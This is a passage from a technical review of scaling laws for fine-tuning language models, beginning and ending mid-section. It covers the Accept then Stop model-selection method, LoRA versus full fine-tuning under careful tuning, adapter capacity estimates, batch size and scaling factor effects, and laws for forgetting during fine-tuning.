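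3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the loss against the logarithm of the dataset size.
4. Halve the subset once more and measure how far the new loss lies from the line. Divide this distance by the standard deviation of the line's residuals.
5. If the result is 5 or less, accept the new point, refit the line and return to step 4. If it is more than 5, discard the point and stop, because the curve has probably bent into the pre-power phase.
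6. Extend the line to the size of the full dataset and read off the predicted loss.

The model with the lowest predicted loss wins.

Suppose the invented model above has a full dataset of 1,638,400 examples and a budget of 1/128 of that, or 12,800. The first three losses are 1.61, 1.77 and 1.94, which lie almost exactly on a line. At 1,600 examples the line predicts 2.13, but the loss is 2.11. That gap is more than 20 times the standard deviation of the residuals, so the algorithm stops. (Real losses are noisier, so it would often accept more points.) Extending the line to the full dataset gives a predicted loss of 0.85, which is below both the true value of 1.08 and the model's floor of 1.

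So the method's predictions of the loss can be very inaccurate. But choosing a model only requires ranking the candidates correctly, and the method can do that if its error is similar for all of them.

Lin and colleagues compared it with three simpler methods: choosing the largest model, the model that does best before any fine-tuning (zero-shot), or the model with the lowest loss after fine-tuning on the largest subset the budget allowed. They tried seven budgets, from 1/512 to 1/8 of the full data, and all figures below are averages over the seven. The first three rows give the correlation between each method's scores and the true results. The last three show how good the chosen model was, on a scale where 0% is the worst of the 30 and 100% is the best.

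| | Accept then Stop | Subset loss | Zero-shot | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, FLAN | 0.63 | 0.34 | −0.11 | −0.21 |
| Correlation, translation | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Correlation, summarization | 0.94 | 0.80 | −0.49 | −0.24 |
| Chosen model, FLAN | 92.1% | 76.4% | 85.3% | 59.6% |
| Chosen model, translation | 99.2% | 99.1% | 84.4% | 22.5% |
| Chosen model, summarization | 95.1% | 79.4% | 71.3% | 71.3% |

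Model size and zero-shot performance predict the full-data result poorly, and on two of the three tasks both are negatively correlated with it. Comparing losses after fine-tuning on a subset is much better, but it picks the wrong model when the loss curves cross. In one comparison of four models, the 124-million-parameter LaMini-GPT finished best on the full data, but at around 10,000 examples both the zero-shot and subset methods ranked a 256-million-parameter Cerebras-GPT model higher.

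The algorithm's advantage over the subset method is smaller in the final choice of model than the correlations suggest. On translation, the subset method picked an equally good model at almost every budget. The percentages for the chosen model jump between a few values because each depends on a single pick per task and budget. Three tasks are also too few to tell how often the algorithm would beat the subset method on a new one.

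At the smallest budget, 1/512 of the data, Lin and colleagues also fitted the full rectified law to each model's runs on small subsets and used it to predict the final loss. The average correlation was 0.59, compared with 0.66 for the straight line and 0.52 for the older law. The straight line thus predicted better at this budget, although the rectified law described the complete curves best. The available subsets run from 3,200 examples down to 200, which gives only five points for fitting the law's four constants. A line has two constants and is much less likely to overfit.

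The method takes little compute because each subset is half the size of the one before, so all the runs on a model together use less than twice the compute of the first. At a budget of 1/256, selection uses at most 1/128 of the compute needed to fine-tune every model on the full dataset. The winner still needs its full run. If all 30 models needed equal compute, the total would be about 1.2 full runs instead of 30, or roughly 24 times less compute.

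In this test, the held-out quantity is dataset size. The algorithm fits a separate line for each model and doesn't use what it learns from one model to predict another. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that it also performs worse when even the largest subset the compute budget allows is in the pre-power phase. And because it selects for loss per token, it can choose a model whose tokens are easier to predict over one that translates better.

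### Why the largest model is not always the best choice

In the joint law of Zhang and colleagues, a larger model gives a lower loss, but the 30 open models show almost no such pattern. The two results are compatible because the Google models share one design and one pretraining recipe, while released models vary in both. For example, two released models with the same number of parameters can differ in shape, with one having many narrow layers and the other a few wide ones.

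*Scale Efficiently* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2021) studied shape directly by pretraining and fine-tuning more than 200 T5 variants with 5 million to 30 billion parameters. In pretraining, performance depended strongly on size and only weakly on shape, as Kaplan and colleagues had found. After fine-tuning on a mixture of language-understanding tasks, the correlation between performance and size largely vanished.

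In one example, a 12-layer model had better pretraining perplexity than a 32-layer model whose feed-forward parts were a quarter as wide. But after fine-tuning, the 12-layer model scored 1.8, 3.4 and 1.4 points lower on the three groups of benchmarks. More generally, Tay and colleagues found that adding depth helped more than adding width. Their deeper, narrower designs had half the parameters of the standard T5-base model, matched its performance and trained 40% faster.

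Tay and colleagues accept that a very large model will beat a tiny one, however well the tiny one is designed. Their claim is about models of similar size, which people usually have to choose between. They also found that changes that helped at one scale did not always help at another, so a design chosen in small experiments may not be the best for a large model.

The effect of shape may also depend on the task. *Benchmarking down-scaled (not so large) pre-trained language models* (2021) cites earlier work in which shape did not strongly affect accuracy after fine-tuning on MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. That result covers one task, while Tay and colleagues used 17.

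Lin and colleagues leave model size out of their law and fit each model separately. Their own runs support this choice, since model size and final performance were negatively correlated on two of the three tasks. They cite Tay's result as a reason, but it is weaker support because Tay and colleagues measured task scores and Lin's law predicts loss.

### Comparing datasets with a short probe

Accept then Stop compares models on a fixed dataset. A company with one preferred model often has to choose among several datasets and training settings instead, and wants to know which runs are worth paying for. A scaling law fitted to one dataset doesn't help much with this choice, because it describes the effect of adding more data of the same kind.

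*TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses a model built from decision trees to predict the final score of a planned run from 24 numbers. Fourteen come from the dataset alone, including its size, the amount of repeated text, the share of near-duplicates, and how well a reference model predicts the text. The other ten come from a probe, a 100-step training run with the planned settings, and include the initial loss, how fast the loss falls, and how stable the gradients are.

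Luo and colleagues carried out more than 1,300 LoRA runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, and predicted accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. On 370 held-out runs, the typical (root-mean-square) error was 1.47 percentage points, and 95.1% of the predictions were within 3 points of the true score. The method also beat a straight-line extrapolation of the probe's loss, so the other numbers add information that isn't in the early loss curve.

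The test was held out, since Luo and colleagues chose the 24 numbers without looking at the 370 runs. But these runs used the same base model and range of settings as the runs that trained the predictor, so it only had to interpolate among similar runs, whereas Lin and colleagues extrapolated to datasets up to 512 times larger. A predictor with an error of 1.47 points could also be unhelpful if most runs have similar scores.

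Each new prediction needs only a 100-step probe, but the predictor first had to be trained on hundreds of completed runs. An organization that constantly fine-tunes the same model already has such a record, but someone choosing a model for a single project does not and would do better with a method like Accept then Stop.

### Reinforcement learning from 32 to 72 billion parameters

Neither of these methods predicts a larger model's performance from runs on smaller ones. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) tried to do this for reinforcement learning, a different kind of fine-tuning in which the model learns from its own answers rather than from target texts. The model writes several solutions to each mathematics problem, and training makes the solutions that score above the group average more likely.

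Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on more than 50,000 problems. What they call test loss is the share of 500 held-out problems that the model gets wrong. It is therefore a task score and not a loss in the usual sense, and "error rate" is a clearer name for it. They describe it with a straight line on logarithmic axes:

log(error rate) = −k(N)·log D + E(N), with k(N) = K/(1 + N₀/N)

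Here E(N) sets the height of the line and is not a floor. The slope k(N) rises with model size but levels off at K, reaching half of K when N equals N₀.

In the first test, Tan and colleagues fitted K and N₀ on models up to 32 billion parameters and predicted the slope at 72 billion. For base models (those without earlier instruction tuning), the fit gave K = 0.163 and N₀ = 17 billion, which predicts a slope of 0.132 at 72 billion. Doubling the data should then cut the error rate by 8.7%, compared with 7.1% at 32 billion parameters and 3.2% at 7 billion. They report that the predicted slope closely matched the 72-billion-parameter runs.

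This extrapolation was more successful than the one that failed at 16 billion parameters in the Google study, over a similar increase in model size (a factor of 2.25 compared with 2). But it predicts less, because the law has no formula for E(N), so the smaller models determine the slope of the 72-billion-parameter line but not its height. The slope is also less certain than the close match suggests. A separate fit to the early part of each model's training gave K = 0.135 and N₀ = 11.5 billion, which implies a cut of 7.7% per doubling at 72 billion parameters.

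The second test used a more detailed formula, which Tan and colleagues put in an appendix as a suggestion for later research:

error rate = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α + λ(N)/(1 + (D/D₀(N))^β)

For a fixed model, this formula is the rectified law in another notation. Multiplying the top and bottom of the last term by D₀^β gives B/(D_l + D^β), with D_l = D₀^β and B = λ·D₀^β. The first two terms add up to the floor, which now depends on model size. The same S-shaped curve therefore describes both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

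Tan and colleagues fitted the shared constants on models up to 32 billion parameters. They then recalibrated two others on the 72-billion-parameter model's own results: λ, which sets how much the model can gain from training, and D₀, which sets how much data it needs to make half of that gain. The resulting curve matched the measured one well across the full range of data, but a forecast would most need to supply those two values. The paper does not report how much of the 72-billion-parameter run they used for the recalibration, so the test mainly shows that the curve has the same shape at the larger size.

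Their other fits suggest why recalibration was necessary. When they fitted each model to only the first 30% of its training, λ rose from 0.07 at 3 billion parameters to 0.33 at 32 billion, then fell to 0.31 at 72 billion. Anyone extending the trend from the smaller models would have predicted too large a gain. D₀ varied between about 3,600 and 5,900 with no clear trend. The same fits closely predicted the remaining 70% of each model's own training, which is a more practical use of the formula.

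The constants also differed for another family of models. Tan and colleagues refitted the straight-line law to Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters. It fitted just as well, but K was 0.087, compared with 0.148 for the instruction-tuned Qwen models. At about 70 billion parameters, doubling the data would cut the error rate by 5.0% for Llama and 7.2% for Qwen.

### Automated searches for scaling laws

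All these formulas began as a person's guess about the shape of the curve, but researchers have started to give this step to AI agents, language models that can write and run code. *SLDBench v2* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark co-authored by Haowei Lin of the rectified-law study, gave eight agents 30 collections of past training results. Each agent had to find a formula that predicted hidden runs at larger scale. None of the collections contains Lin and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, and most concern pretraining or the performance of pretrained models, so the results are only indirect evidence about fine-tuning.

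With all the smaller runs available, the agents' formulas had a median R² of 0.72 to 0.75 on the hidden runs, compared with 0.46 for a standard power law. An R² of 1 is a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The comparison favors the agents, because Meng and colleagues deliberately kept only collections on which the standard law did poorly.

The agents did much worse when they had to choose which runs to spend compute on. Their median R² fell to between 0.24 and 0.57, largely because they preferred runs that needed little compute. In a test with a fixed formula, spending 2% of the full compute on the smallest runs in every group, such as every model family, gave a median R² of −1.46. Spending the same amount on a mixture of small and large runs within each group raised it to about zero. Small runs alone show little about how a curve bends, which is also why Accept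 then Stop does poorly when its whole budget falls in the pre-power phase.

When the formula is already known, software can choose more informative runs. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that looks for the runs that would best distinguish between curves that agree on the runs so far but diverge at the target scale. It often came close to the accuracy of a full fit with about 10% of the budget. For fine-tuning, the same reasoning favours training on one or two larger subsets over many small ones, although neither study tested this on fine-tuning runs.

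## LoRA against full fine-tuning when both are well tuned

Zhang and colleagues gave each method a single learning rate, which may explain part of their result comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning. Two other studies compared the methods directly and got different results. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) found that LoRA performed worse than full fine-tuning. *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) found that the two performed equally well on datasets typical of post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into a usable assistant.

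The results conflict less than they seem to. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, accepts that LoRA falls behind when the dataset is so large that fine-tuning resembles pretraining. It attributes this to the limited amount of information that LoRA's small matrices, together called an adapter, can store. It is still unclear how large a dataset must be to exceed the adapter's capacity, and how much of the gap in older comparisons came from poor settings instead.

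### A learning-rate sweep for every run

Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models for one epoch on each of two datasets, Tulu 3 (instruction following) and part of OpenThoughts3 (worked reasoning). It compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 and tried a range of learning rates for every condition. Each plotted curve shows, at each step, the lowest loss reached by that step with any of those learning rates.

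Full fine-tuning and high-rank LoRA followed nearly the same curve, with loss falling linearly in the logarithm of the number of steps. The one-variable law A/D^β + E is also nearly linear in log D over a limited range, because (D/D₀)^−β is close to 1 − β·ln(D/D₀) when β is small and D is not too far from D₀. Low-rank adapters followed the same curve at first, but their loss then rose above it, sooner at lower ranks. Their loss kept falling, but more slowly, so limited capacity reduced progress per example rather than setting a fixed floor.

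High-rank LoRA did not exactly match full fine-tuning with a 1-billion-parameter model. It did better on one dataset and worse on the other, though the differences may be random variation.

Across 14 Llama and Qwen models, the best learning rate for LoRA was about 10 times the best one for full fine-tuning. The fitted ratio was 9.8 and did not change with the width of the model. Using the same rate for both methods therefore puts LoRA at a disadvantage. The 2024 Google study avoided this by setting its LoRA rate to exactly ten times its rate for full fine-tuning.

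One learning rate also suits almost every rank. Most implementations use W + (s/r)·BA in place of W + BA, where s is a constant called the scaling factor (papers usually write it as α). The product BA is a sum of r matrices, each the product of one column of B and the matching row of A. At the first training step, each of these matrices changes by the same amount on average, so dividing by r makes the expected change to the model the same at every rank. Over longer runs the best learning rate depends on rank, but it differs by less than a factor of 2 between rank 4 and rank 512.

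Large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning. On a 10,000-example subset of OpenThoughts3, the gap between the methods grew with batch size, the number of examples averaged over before each update, and raising the rank did not close it. Thinking Machines Lab suspects that the gap arises because LoRA's product of two matrices is harder to optimize than a single matrix. Both methods did best with small batches, so using them may avoid the problem in practice.

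LoRA also did worse when it adapted only the attention layers, which the original LoRA paper had recommended. On Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-256 adapter on the attention layers (250 million parameters) did worse than a rank-128 adapter on the feed-forward layers (240 million). Adapting both kinds of layer was no better than adapting the feed-forward layers alone. Many later papers followed the original advice, so their comparisons probably understate what LoRA can do.

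The Google study does not seem to have applied LoRA only to the attention matrices. At rank 4, its LoRA trains 2.3 million parameters, or 0.19% of the model's total of about 1.2 billion. Adapting only the attention matrices would train about 1 million, assuming four matrices of 2,048 × 2,048 in each of 16 layers.

All these comparisons count training steps, but a LoRA step needs less compute, so LoRA is more efficient if both methods reach the same loss after the same number of steps. For each token, full fine-tuning performs about 3d² multiplications on a d × d weight matrix: d² to compute the output, d² to pass the gradient back to earlier layers, and d² to compute the gradient for the weights. LoRA skips the last of these and adds about 6dr for its own two matrices. With d = 4,096 and r = 128, it needs about 73% as much compute as full fine-tuning. The saving disappears at r = d/6, which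 is about rank 680 for this matrix.

### How much an adapter can hold

When Llama-3.1-8B was trained with reinforcement learning on two sets of mathematics problems, LoRA matched the peak accuracy of full fine-tuning to within the noise in the runs, even at rank 1. Larger runs with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on harder problems gave the same result.

Thinking Machines Lab had expected this from a count of the information that the training provides. Each solution the model writes earns a single reward and so provides about one bit. The run on the MATH dataset used about 10,000 problems with 32 solutions each:

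10,000 × 32 × 1 bit = 320,000 bits

A rank-1 adapter for this model has about 3 million parameters, almost ten times that number of bits. The bit count is an upper limit, because a model that never earns a reward learns nothing from its attempts. The same calculation for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, gives 10,400 steps × 32 questions × 16 answers, or 5.3 million bits. Thinking Machines Lab predicts that LoRA could reproduce that training run too, but did not test this.

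Supervised fine-tuning provides far more information, because the model learns from every token of the target text. Language models typically have a loss of about 0.69 nats per token, which equals one bit, so storing a text word for word takes about one bit per token. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models can store about 2 bits per parameter after long training. By this estimate, an adapter can hold about twice as many tokens as it has parameters.

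For Llama-3.1-8B with every layer adapted, each unit of rank adds about 2.75 million parameters, which gives:

| Rank | Parameters trained | Tokens the adapter could store |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 million | 5.5 million |
| 16 | 44 million | 88 million |
| 128 | 350 million | 700 million |
| 512 | 1.4 billion | 2.8 billion |

A dataset of 100,000 examples with 500-token answers has 50 million target tokens and would fit in a rank-10 adapter. A million reasoning traces of 2,000 tokens each would need a rank of about 360.

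These figures are rough and could be wrong in either direction. A model does not have to memorize its training data to do better on new text, so the estimate overstates the capacity it needs. But adapters reach 2 bits per parameter only after long training, if at all, and probably store much less after a single pass over the data. Thinking Machines Lab says it cannot yet accurately predict when LoRA will perform worse than full fine-tuning.

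Capacity could also explain the near-zero rank exponents in the Google study, where the LoRA runs used at most 100,000 examples. If the average German translation is about 30 tokens long, 100,000 examples contain about 3 million tokens. At the loss those models reached, about 1.6 bits per token, storing them all would take roughly 4.8 million bits. The rank-4 adapter, the smallest in the study, has 2.3 million parameters and could hold about 4.6 million bits, so memorizing the entire dataset would roughly fill it. The rank-128 adapter would have about 30 times the capacity needed.

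This is an inference that neither study tested. A direct test would repeat the experiment with several million examples at ranks 4 and 128. If capacity is the explanation, the curves for the two ranks should separate as the data grows. The joint law of Zhang and colleagues could not describe that result. It is multiplicative, so rank has the same proportional effect at every dataset size, whereas a capacity limit would make rank matter only once the dataset is large enough.

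### Fitted laws for rank

Experiments on memorization find the effect of rank that the Google study did not. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, trained adapters to reproduce a text word for word and measured how far the loss on that text fell. They describe the fall with what they call the Parametric Memory Law:

ΔL = C·r^α/ℓ^β + b

Here the gain ΔL is the loss before training minus the loss after it, r is the rank and ℓ is the length of the text in tokens. C, α and β are positive constants, so a higher rank increases the gain and a longer text reduces it. To keep the same gain on a longer text, the rank must grow in proportion to ℓ^(β/α).

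The law fits closely. Xu and colleagues used two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, and replaced between 0% and 100% of the tokens in the text with random ones. One set of constants for all six mixtures explained 98.7% of the variance on Llama and 98.3% on Qwen. A list of names and phone numbers gave similar results. However, these figures measure the fit only on the runs used to set the constants, and the paper doesn't test the law on held-out runs with higher ranks or longer texts.

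The law applies only to adapters that are too small for their training text. The gain cannot exceed the initial loss, so it must level off as rank increases, and Xu and colleagues excluded runs whose final loss was 0.69 or less. The law also describes training loss, so it cannot be used to predict which rank will work best on new text.

Even for memorization, the limit was sometimes the training method rather than the adapter's rank. At some positions in the text, the model gave the correct token a probability below one half however high the rank was, and one such error can make the rest of the output wrong. Xu and colleagues changed the training to ignore tokens the model had already learned. On random text, a rank-256 adapter for Qwen3 recalled 48% of tokens after ordinary fine-tuning and 100% after the modified version, averaged over lengths from 50 to 10,000 tokens.

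*Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (Back, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that counting parameters is not enough. The paper tested ranks from 2 to 1,024 on 1,000 to 20,000 tokens of invented phone numbers and altered facts. Higher ranks stored more before recall began to fail, but the amount stored per parameter peaked at low ranks. With 64,000 tokens of phone numbers, a single large adapter failed, while several small ones with the same total parameter count remained highly accurate. That comparison assumed the system always picked the adapter holding the right number. In a test on questions about research papers, choosing the adapter automatically lost much of the benefit.

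For facts in question-and-answer form, rank stopped helping much sooner. Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on 1.25 million questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For ranks from 2 to 64, they fitted

L(r) = 0.102/r^0.913 + 0.537

The fitted loss falls from 0.591 at rank 2 to 0.545 at rank 16, and then only to 0.539 at rank 64. Unlimited rank would lower it by another 0.002.

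The curve shows how rank affects generalization from the training set. It does not measure how much LoRA can store, because the test questions rely on facts that were not in that set, and no adapter, however large, could have learned them from it.

Dhankhar and colleagues also fitted laws for model size, using rank 16 for LoRA. The loss is 110/N^0.250 under LoRA and 90.6/N^0.249 under full fine-tuning. The exponents are nearly equal, so doubling the model size lowers the loss by about 16% with either method. At every size, the loss is also about 16% lower under full fine-tuning than under LoRA. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the fitted loss under full fine-tuning is 0.47, well below the rank law's floor of 0.537, so a higher rank would not close the gap. Thinking Machines Lab would expect LoRA to match full fine-tuning until the adapter runs out of capacity. Either LoRA is worse at this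 task for some other reason, or its settings were poor. Poor settings are possible because the rank experiment kept all of them fixed except the scaling factor.

### Rank as a partial substitute for model size

In one large study, raising a small model's LoRA rank made up for most of a bigger model's advantage. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, fine-tuned 14 models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. The dataset, Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices from 160 experiments. They varied model size, LoRA rank and the amount of data separately.

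The gain from fine-tuning was smaller for larger base models. At rank 16, the loss of the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell from 0.731 to 0.528, a gain of 0.203. For the 14-billion-parameter version, it fell from 0.647 to 0.509, a gain of 0.138. Llama models showed the same pattern, with gains of 0.295 at 1 billion parameters and 0.158 at 8 billion. The larger models already predicted the choices better before fine-tuning and had less room to improve.

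The result broadly supports the multiplicative joint law, which also predicts that larger models benefit less from data. It does not test the law's formula, because it compares some fine-tuning with none, while the formula describes the benefit of adding more fine-tuning data. Over four successive doublings of the data, the loss of the 14-billion-parameter model fell by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008. The gains shrank by about 20% per doubling on average, which corresponds to a data exponent of about 0.33. If that trend continued forever, all further data of the same kind would lower the loss by only about 0.03.

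A higher rank could make up for a much smaller model. The 0.6-billion-parameter model at rank 64 had a loss of 0.513, slightly better than the 0.516 of the 14-billion-parameter model at rank 4. Oh and Gobet also reproduced Centaur, an earlier 70-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the same data. The smallest model that matched it had 8 billion parameters at rank 4, 3 billion at rank 8, 1.7 billion at rank 16 and 0.6 billion at rank 32.

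Limited adapter capacity may explain part of this. At about one bit per choice, the dataset contains roughly 11 million bits, while a rank-4 adapter for the smallest Qwen3 model has about 2.5 million parameters and could hold 5 million bits. But the same model still improved between rank 16 and rank 64, even though by this estimate a rank-16 adapter could already hold the whole dataset.

Faster learning could also explain some of the apparent benefit of higher rank. Oh and Gobet used one learning rate for every rank and a version of LoRA that divides BA by √r instead of r. By Thinking Machines Lab's argument, the expected size of the first update then grows with √r. If the scaling factor stayed the same, moving from rank 4 to rank 64 also made the early updates about four times as large. Only a learning-rate sweep at each rank would separate the two effects.

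Model size still mattered for new kinds of experiment. On 18 experiments outside the training data, the losses of eight Qwen3 and Llama models ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, whereas on Psych-101 they differed by at most 0.028. After fine-tuning, a Qwen3 model ten times larger had a loss 0.014 lower on Psych-101 and 0.104 lower on the new experiments. Oh and Gobet tested different ranks only on Psych-101, so a high rank may not make up for a small model when the task changes.

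### Batch size, scaling factor and the ranking of methods

Settings that papers often copy from earlier work can decide which method looks best. The clearest example involves two versions of LoRA, PiSSA and MiLoRA. PiSSA starts training from the directions in which a pretrained weight matrix acts most strongly, and MiLoRA starts from the weakest ones. The papers that introduced them each reported an improvement over ordinary LoRA on what appear to be the same benchmarks.

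Lee and Lee (2026), in *Beware of the Batch Size*, traced the contradiction between the PiSSA and MiLoRA results to batch size. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 100,000 mathematics examples with LoRA, PiSSA and MiLoRA, tuning the learning rate separately for every batch size. PiSSA beat MiLoRA with large batches but lost to it with small ones, and each original paper had used batch sizes that favoured its own method. Ordinary LoRA beat both at its best batch size. Changing only the batch size could change accuracy by more than 10 percentage points.

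The best batch size hardly changed with rank or model size (7 or 13 billion parameters), but larger datasets allowed larger batches. Lee and Lee therefore recommend tuning batch size on a small model with a low rank and the full dataset. They also dispute the common rule that smaller batches are always better for LoRA, since accuracy did not rise steadily as batch size fell. Large batches do harm partly because they mean fewer updates in a single pass over the data. When the number of updates was fixed, larger batches helped until the benefit levelled off. None of these experiments included full fine-tuning.

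The scaling factor s has a similar effect, and here the evidence does include full fine-tuning. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) compares the methods on Llama-2-7B, using the average score on mathematics, programming and common-sense tests:

| | Rank 16 | Rank 128 |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, usual settings (s = r) | 29.4 | 33.5 |
| LoRA, learning rate tuned | 40.2 | 42.7 |
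| LoRA, scaling factor tuned | 41.5 | 44.9 |
| Full fine-tuning | 44.6 | 44.6 |

With the usual settings, rank-128 LoRA scores 11 points below full fine-tuning. With a tuned scaling factor it scores 0.3 points above, so most of the 11-point gap came from LoRA's settings. The full fine-tuning score comes from an earlier paper, and the table does not mark it as tuned, so full fine-tuning might score higher than LoRA again after a proper sweep.

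Raising s differs from raising the learning rate η because LoRA trains two matrices at once. If one step changes A by ΔA and B by ΔB, the change to the model's weights is

(s/r)·(B·ΔA + ΔB·A) + (s/r)·ΔB·ΔA

The first part follows the gradient of the loss. The second is a side effect of multiplying two matrices that have both changed, and it need not reduce the loss. With the Adam optimizer, ΔA and ΔB are each proportional to η, so the first part grows with η and the second with η². A larger s multiplies both parts by the same factor, so a large s with a small η gives the same useful change with less of the side effect.

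*The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* argues that LoRA needs ten times the usual learning rate only because people set the scaling factor, s, too low. It finds that at the learning rate that suits full fine-tuning, the best s is about 256·√r, or roughly 2,900 at rank 128. Thinking Machines Lab used s = 32 at every rank and reports that it could not improve on its settings. Both groups trained Llama 3 models on Tulu 3, so the disagreement is hard to attribute to the task. One possible reason is that the best s lies far outside the range people normally try.

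LoRA sometimes trailed full fine-tuning even with better settings. In another experiment from the same paper, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained on 350,000 reasoning traces covering mathematics, programming and science. Full fine-tuning averaged 44.1, while LoRA with the larger scaling factor averaged 42.8 at rank 256 and 39.4 at rank 64. Limited adapter capacity is a plausible reason. Even if the traces averaged only 2,000 tokens, they would contain 700 million tokens, more than twice what a rank-64 adapter for this model could store according to the capacity estimate.

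The paper's results on a 1.5-billion-parameter model seem to contradict the finding that LoRA easily matches full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning. LoRA with the usual settings averaged 29.1 and full fine-tuning 39.1, but this comparison deserves little weight because some of the scores look more like errors in scoring or reporting than real differences in ability. One of the LoRA runs scored exactly zero on MATH-500, a standard mathematics test, and the model scored only 31% on it before training, compared with 87% for the 7-billion-parameter version.

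In the older scaling laws, a curve labelled "LoRA" therefore describes LoRA with one particular set of settings. Those settings can distort the fitted exponents as well as the height of the curve. If the best batch size rises with the amount of data, a fixed large batch hurts the smallest datasets most and makes the fitted data exponent too steep. Zhang and colleagues used batches of only 16 for LoRA, which limits this problem. A scaling factor that is too small hurts performance more at high ranks, so it makes rank look less useful than it is. That is a second possible explanation for the near-zero rank exponents reported in 2024. It could also have flattened the curve of Dhankhar and colleagues, who set s to 2r. At rank 64 that gives 128, while the square-root rule gives about 2,000.

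The critical data sizes, at which full fine-tuning overtakes LoRA, were already unreliable because the fitted curves are so close together, and they are the results least likely to hold with better tuning. If Thinking Machines Lab is right, well-tuned curves do not cross, but coincide until the adapter reaches capacity. That point depends on the rank and on the number of tokens in the dataset, so a critical size given in examples for one adapter would not apply to another.

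## Forgetting and overfitting when fine-tuning data is scarce

Fine-tuning on a small dataset can make a model worse in two ways. In overfitting, the model memorizes its examples, so its loss on new text of the same kind rises while its loss on the training text keeps falling. In forgetting, its loss on the pretraining data rises. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fitted one law for the best loss a model reaches before it overfits and another for how much it has forgotten by then. They also tested a common remedy, replay or pretraining data injection, which mixes a little pretraining text into the fine-tuning data.

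### 1,500 runs on twelve kinds of text

Bethune and colleagues pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on RedPajama-V2, a large collection of web text. They then fine-tuned all of the models' parameters on twelve domains from the Pile, a collection of text sorted by source. The domains include Wikipedia, arXiv papers, court opinions, computer code and mathematics problems.

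They kept 300,000, 900,000, 3 million, 9 million or 30 million tokens from each domain. The share of pretraining text in the mix, p, was 0, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% or 5%. Five model sizes, five dataset sizes, five values of p and twelve domains give 1,500 runs.

Each run lasted 12,000 steps, long enough for the model to overfit. The loss on held-out text from the domain fell and then rose, and Bethune and colleagues recorded both losses at the point where this held-out loss was lowest. Their laws therefore describe the best point of each run, as the Google curves do.

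The loss at the bottom of the U is a good measure because it depends little on the learning rate. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* tests this on small BERT models fine-tuned to match search queries with relevant passages. Across five learning rates spanning a factor of 16, the lowest loss varied by 0.02 on average. Increasing the data from 5,000 to 320,000 query–passage pairs lowered it by about 0.65.

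### Some domains need data and others need a larger model

Bethune and colleagues modelled the fine-tuning loss with the multiplicative law from the Google study, A/(N^α·D^β) + E, where D is the number of distinct tokens. The law leaves out p, which had little effect on this loss. The law's average error was 0.89%, compared with 1.36% for the additive form. The multiplicative form also fitted the search models better, with a typical error of 0.035 against 0.076. These results support the multiplicative form more strongly than those of the Google study, in which the two forms were nearly tied.

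The exponents differ greatly between domains, even though the models and training settings are the same. The last two columns show how much of the reducible loss each doubling removes.

| Domain | α (model size) | β (data) | Doubling the model | Doubling the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 0.06 | 0.19 | 4% | 12% |
| European Parliament | 0.12 | 0.17 | 8% | 11% |
| GitHub code | 0.14 | 0.12 | 9% | 8% |
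| arXiv papers | 0.17 | 0.10 | 11% | 7% |
| Court opinions | 0.19 | 0.05 | 12% | 3% |
| Wikipedia | 0.13 | 0.02 | 9% | 1.4% |
| OpenWebText2 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 9% | 0.7% |

Bethune and colleagues attribute the contrast between mathematics and Wikipedia to how much each differs from the pretraining text. The models already learned a lot about text like Wikipedia during pretraining, so training on more of it adds little. The mathematics problems look very different from ordinary web pages, so the models still have much to learn from them.

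The percentages exaggerate the difference because Wikipedia has far more reducible loss. For the 41-million-parameter model, the fitted laws predict that increasing the data from 300,000 to 30 million tokens lowers the loss by about 0.3 on mathematics and 0.2 on Wikipedia. The effect of model size differs much more between the two datasets. With 3 million tokens, switching from the smallest model to the largest lowers the loss by about 0.06 on mathematics and 0.8 on Wikipedia.

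The floors are no more reliable here than in earlier studies. For the Enron emails, the fitted value is 0.00.

### The forgetting law

Bethune and colleagues describe the loss on pretraining text after fine-tuning as

L_pt = L₀ + A·D^β/((1 + B·p)·N)^α + E

L₀ is the model's loss on that text before fine-tuning, and is measured rather than fitted. The other constants have separate values for each domain and are unrelated to those in the fine-tuning law.

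Forgetting increases with the amount of fine-tuning data, which is in the numerator. With a larger dataset, the model takes more steps to reach its best checkpoint and has more time to drift from its pretrained state. Larger models forget less, since model size N is in the denominator. Replay has the same effect on forgetting as multiplying N by 1 + B·p.

For arXiv papers, A = 1,523, B = 544, α = 0.74 and β = 0.30. With the smallest model, 30 million tokens and no replay, the middle term is

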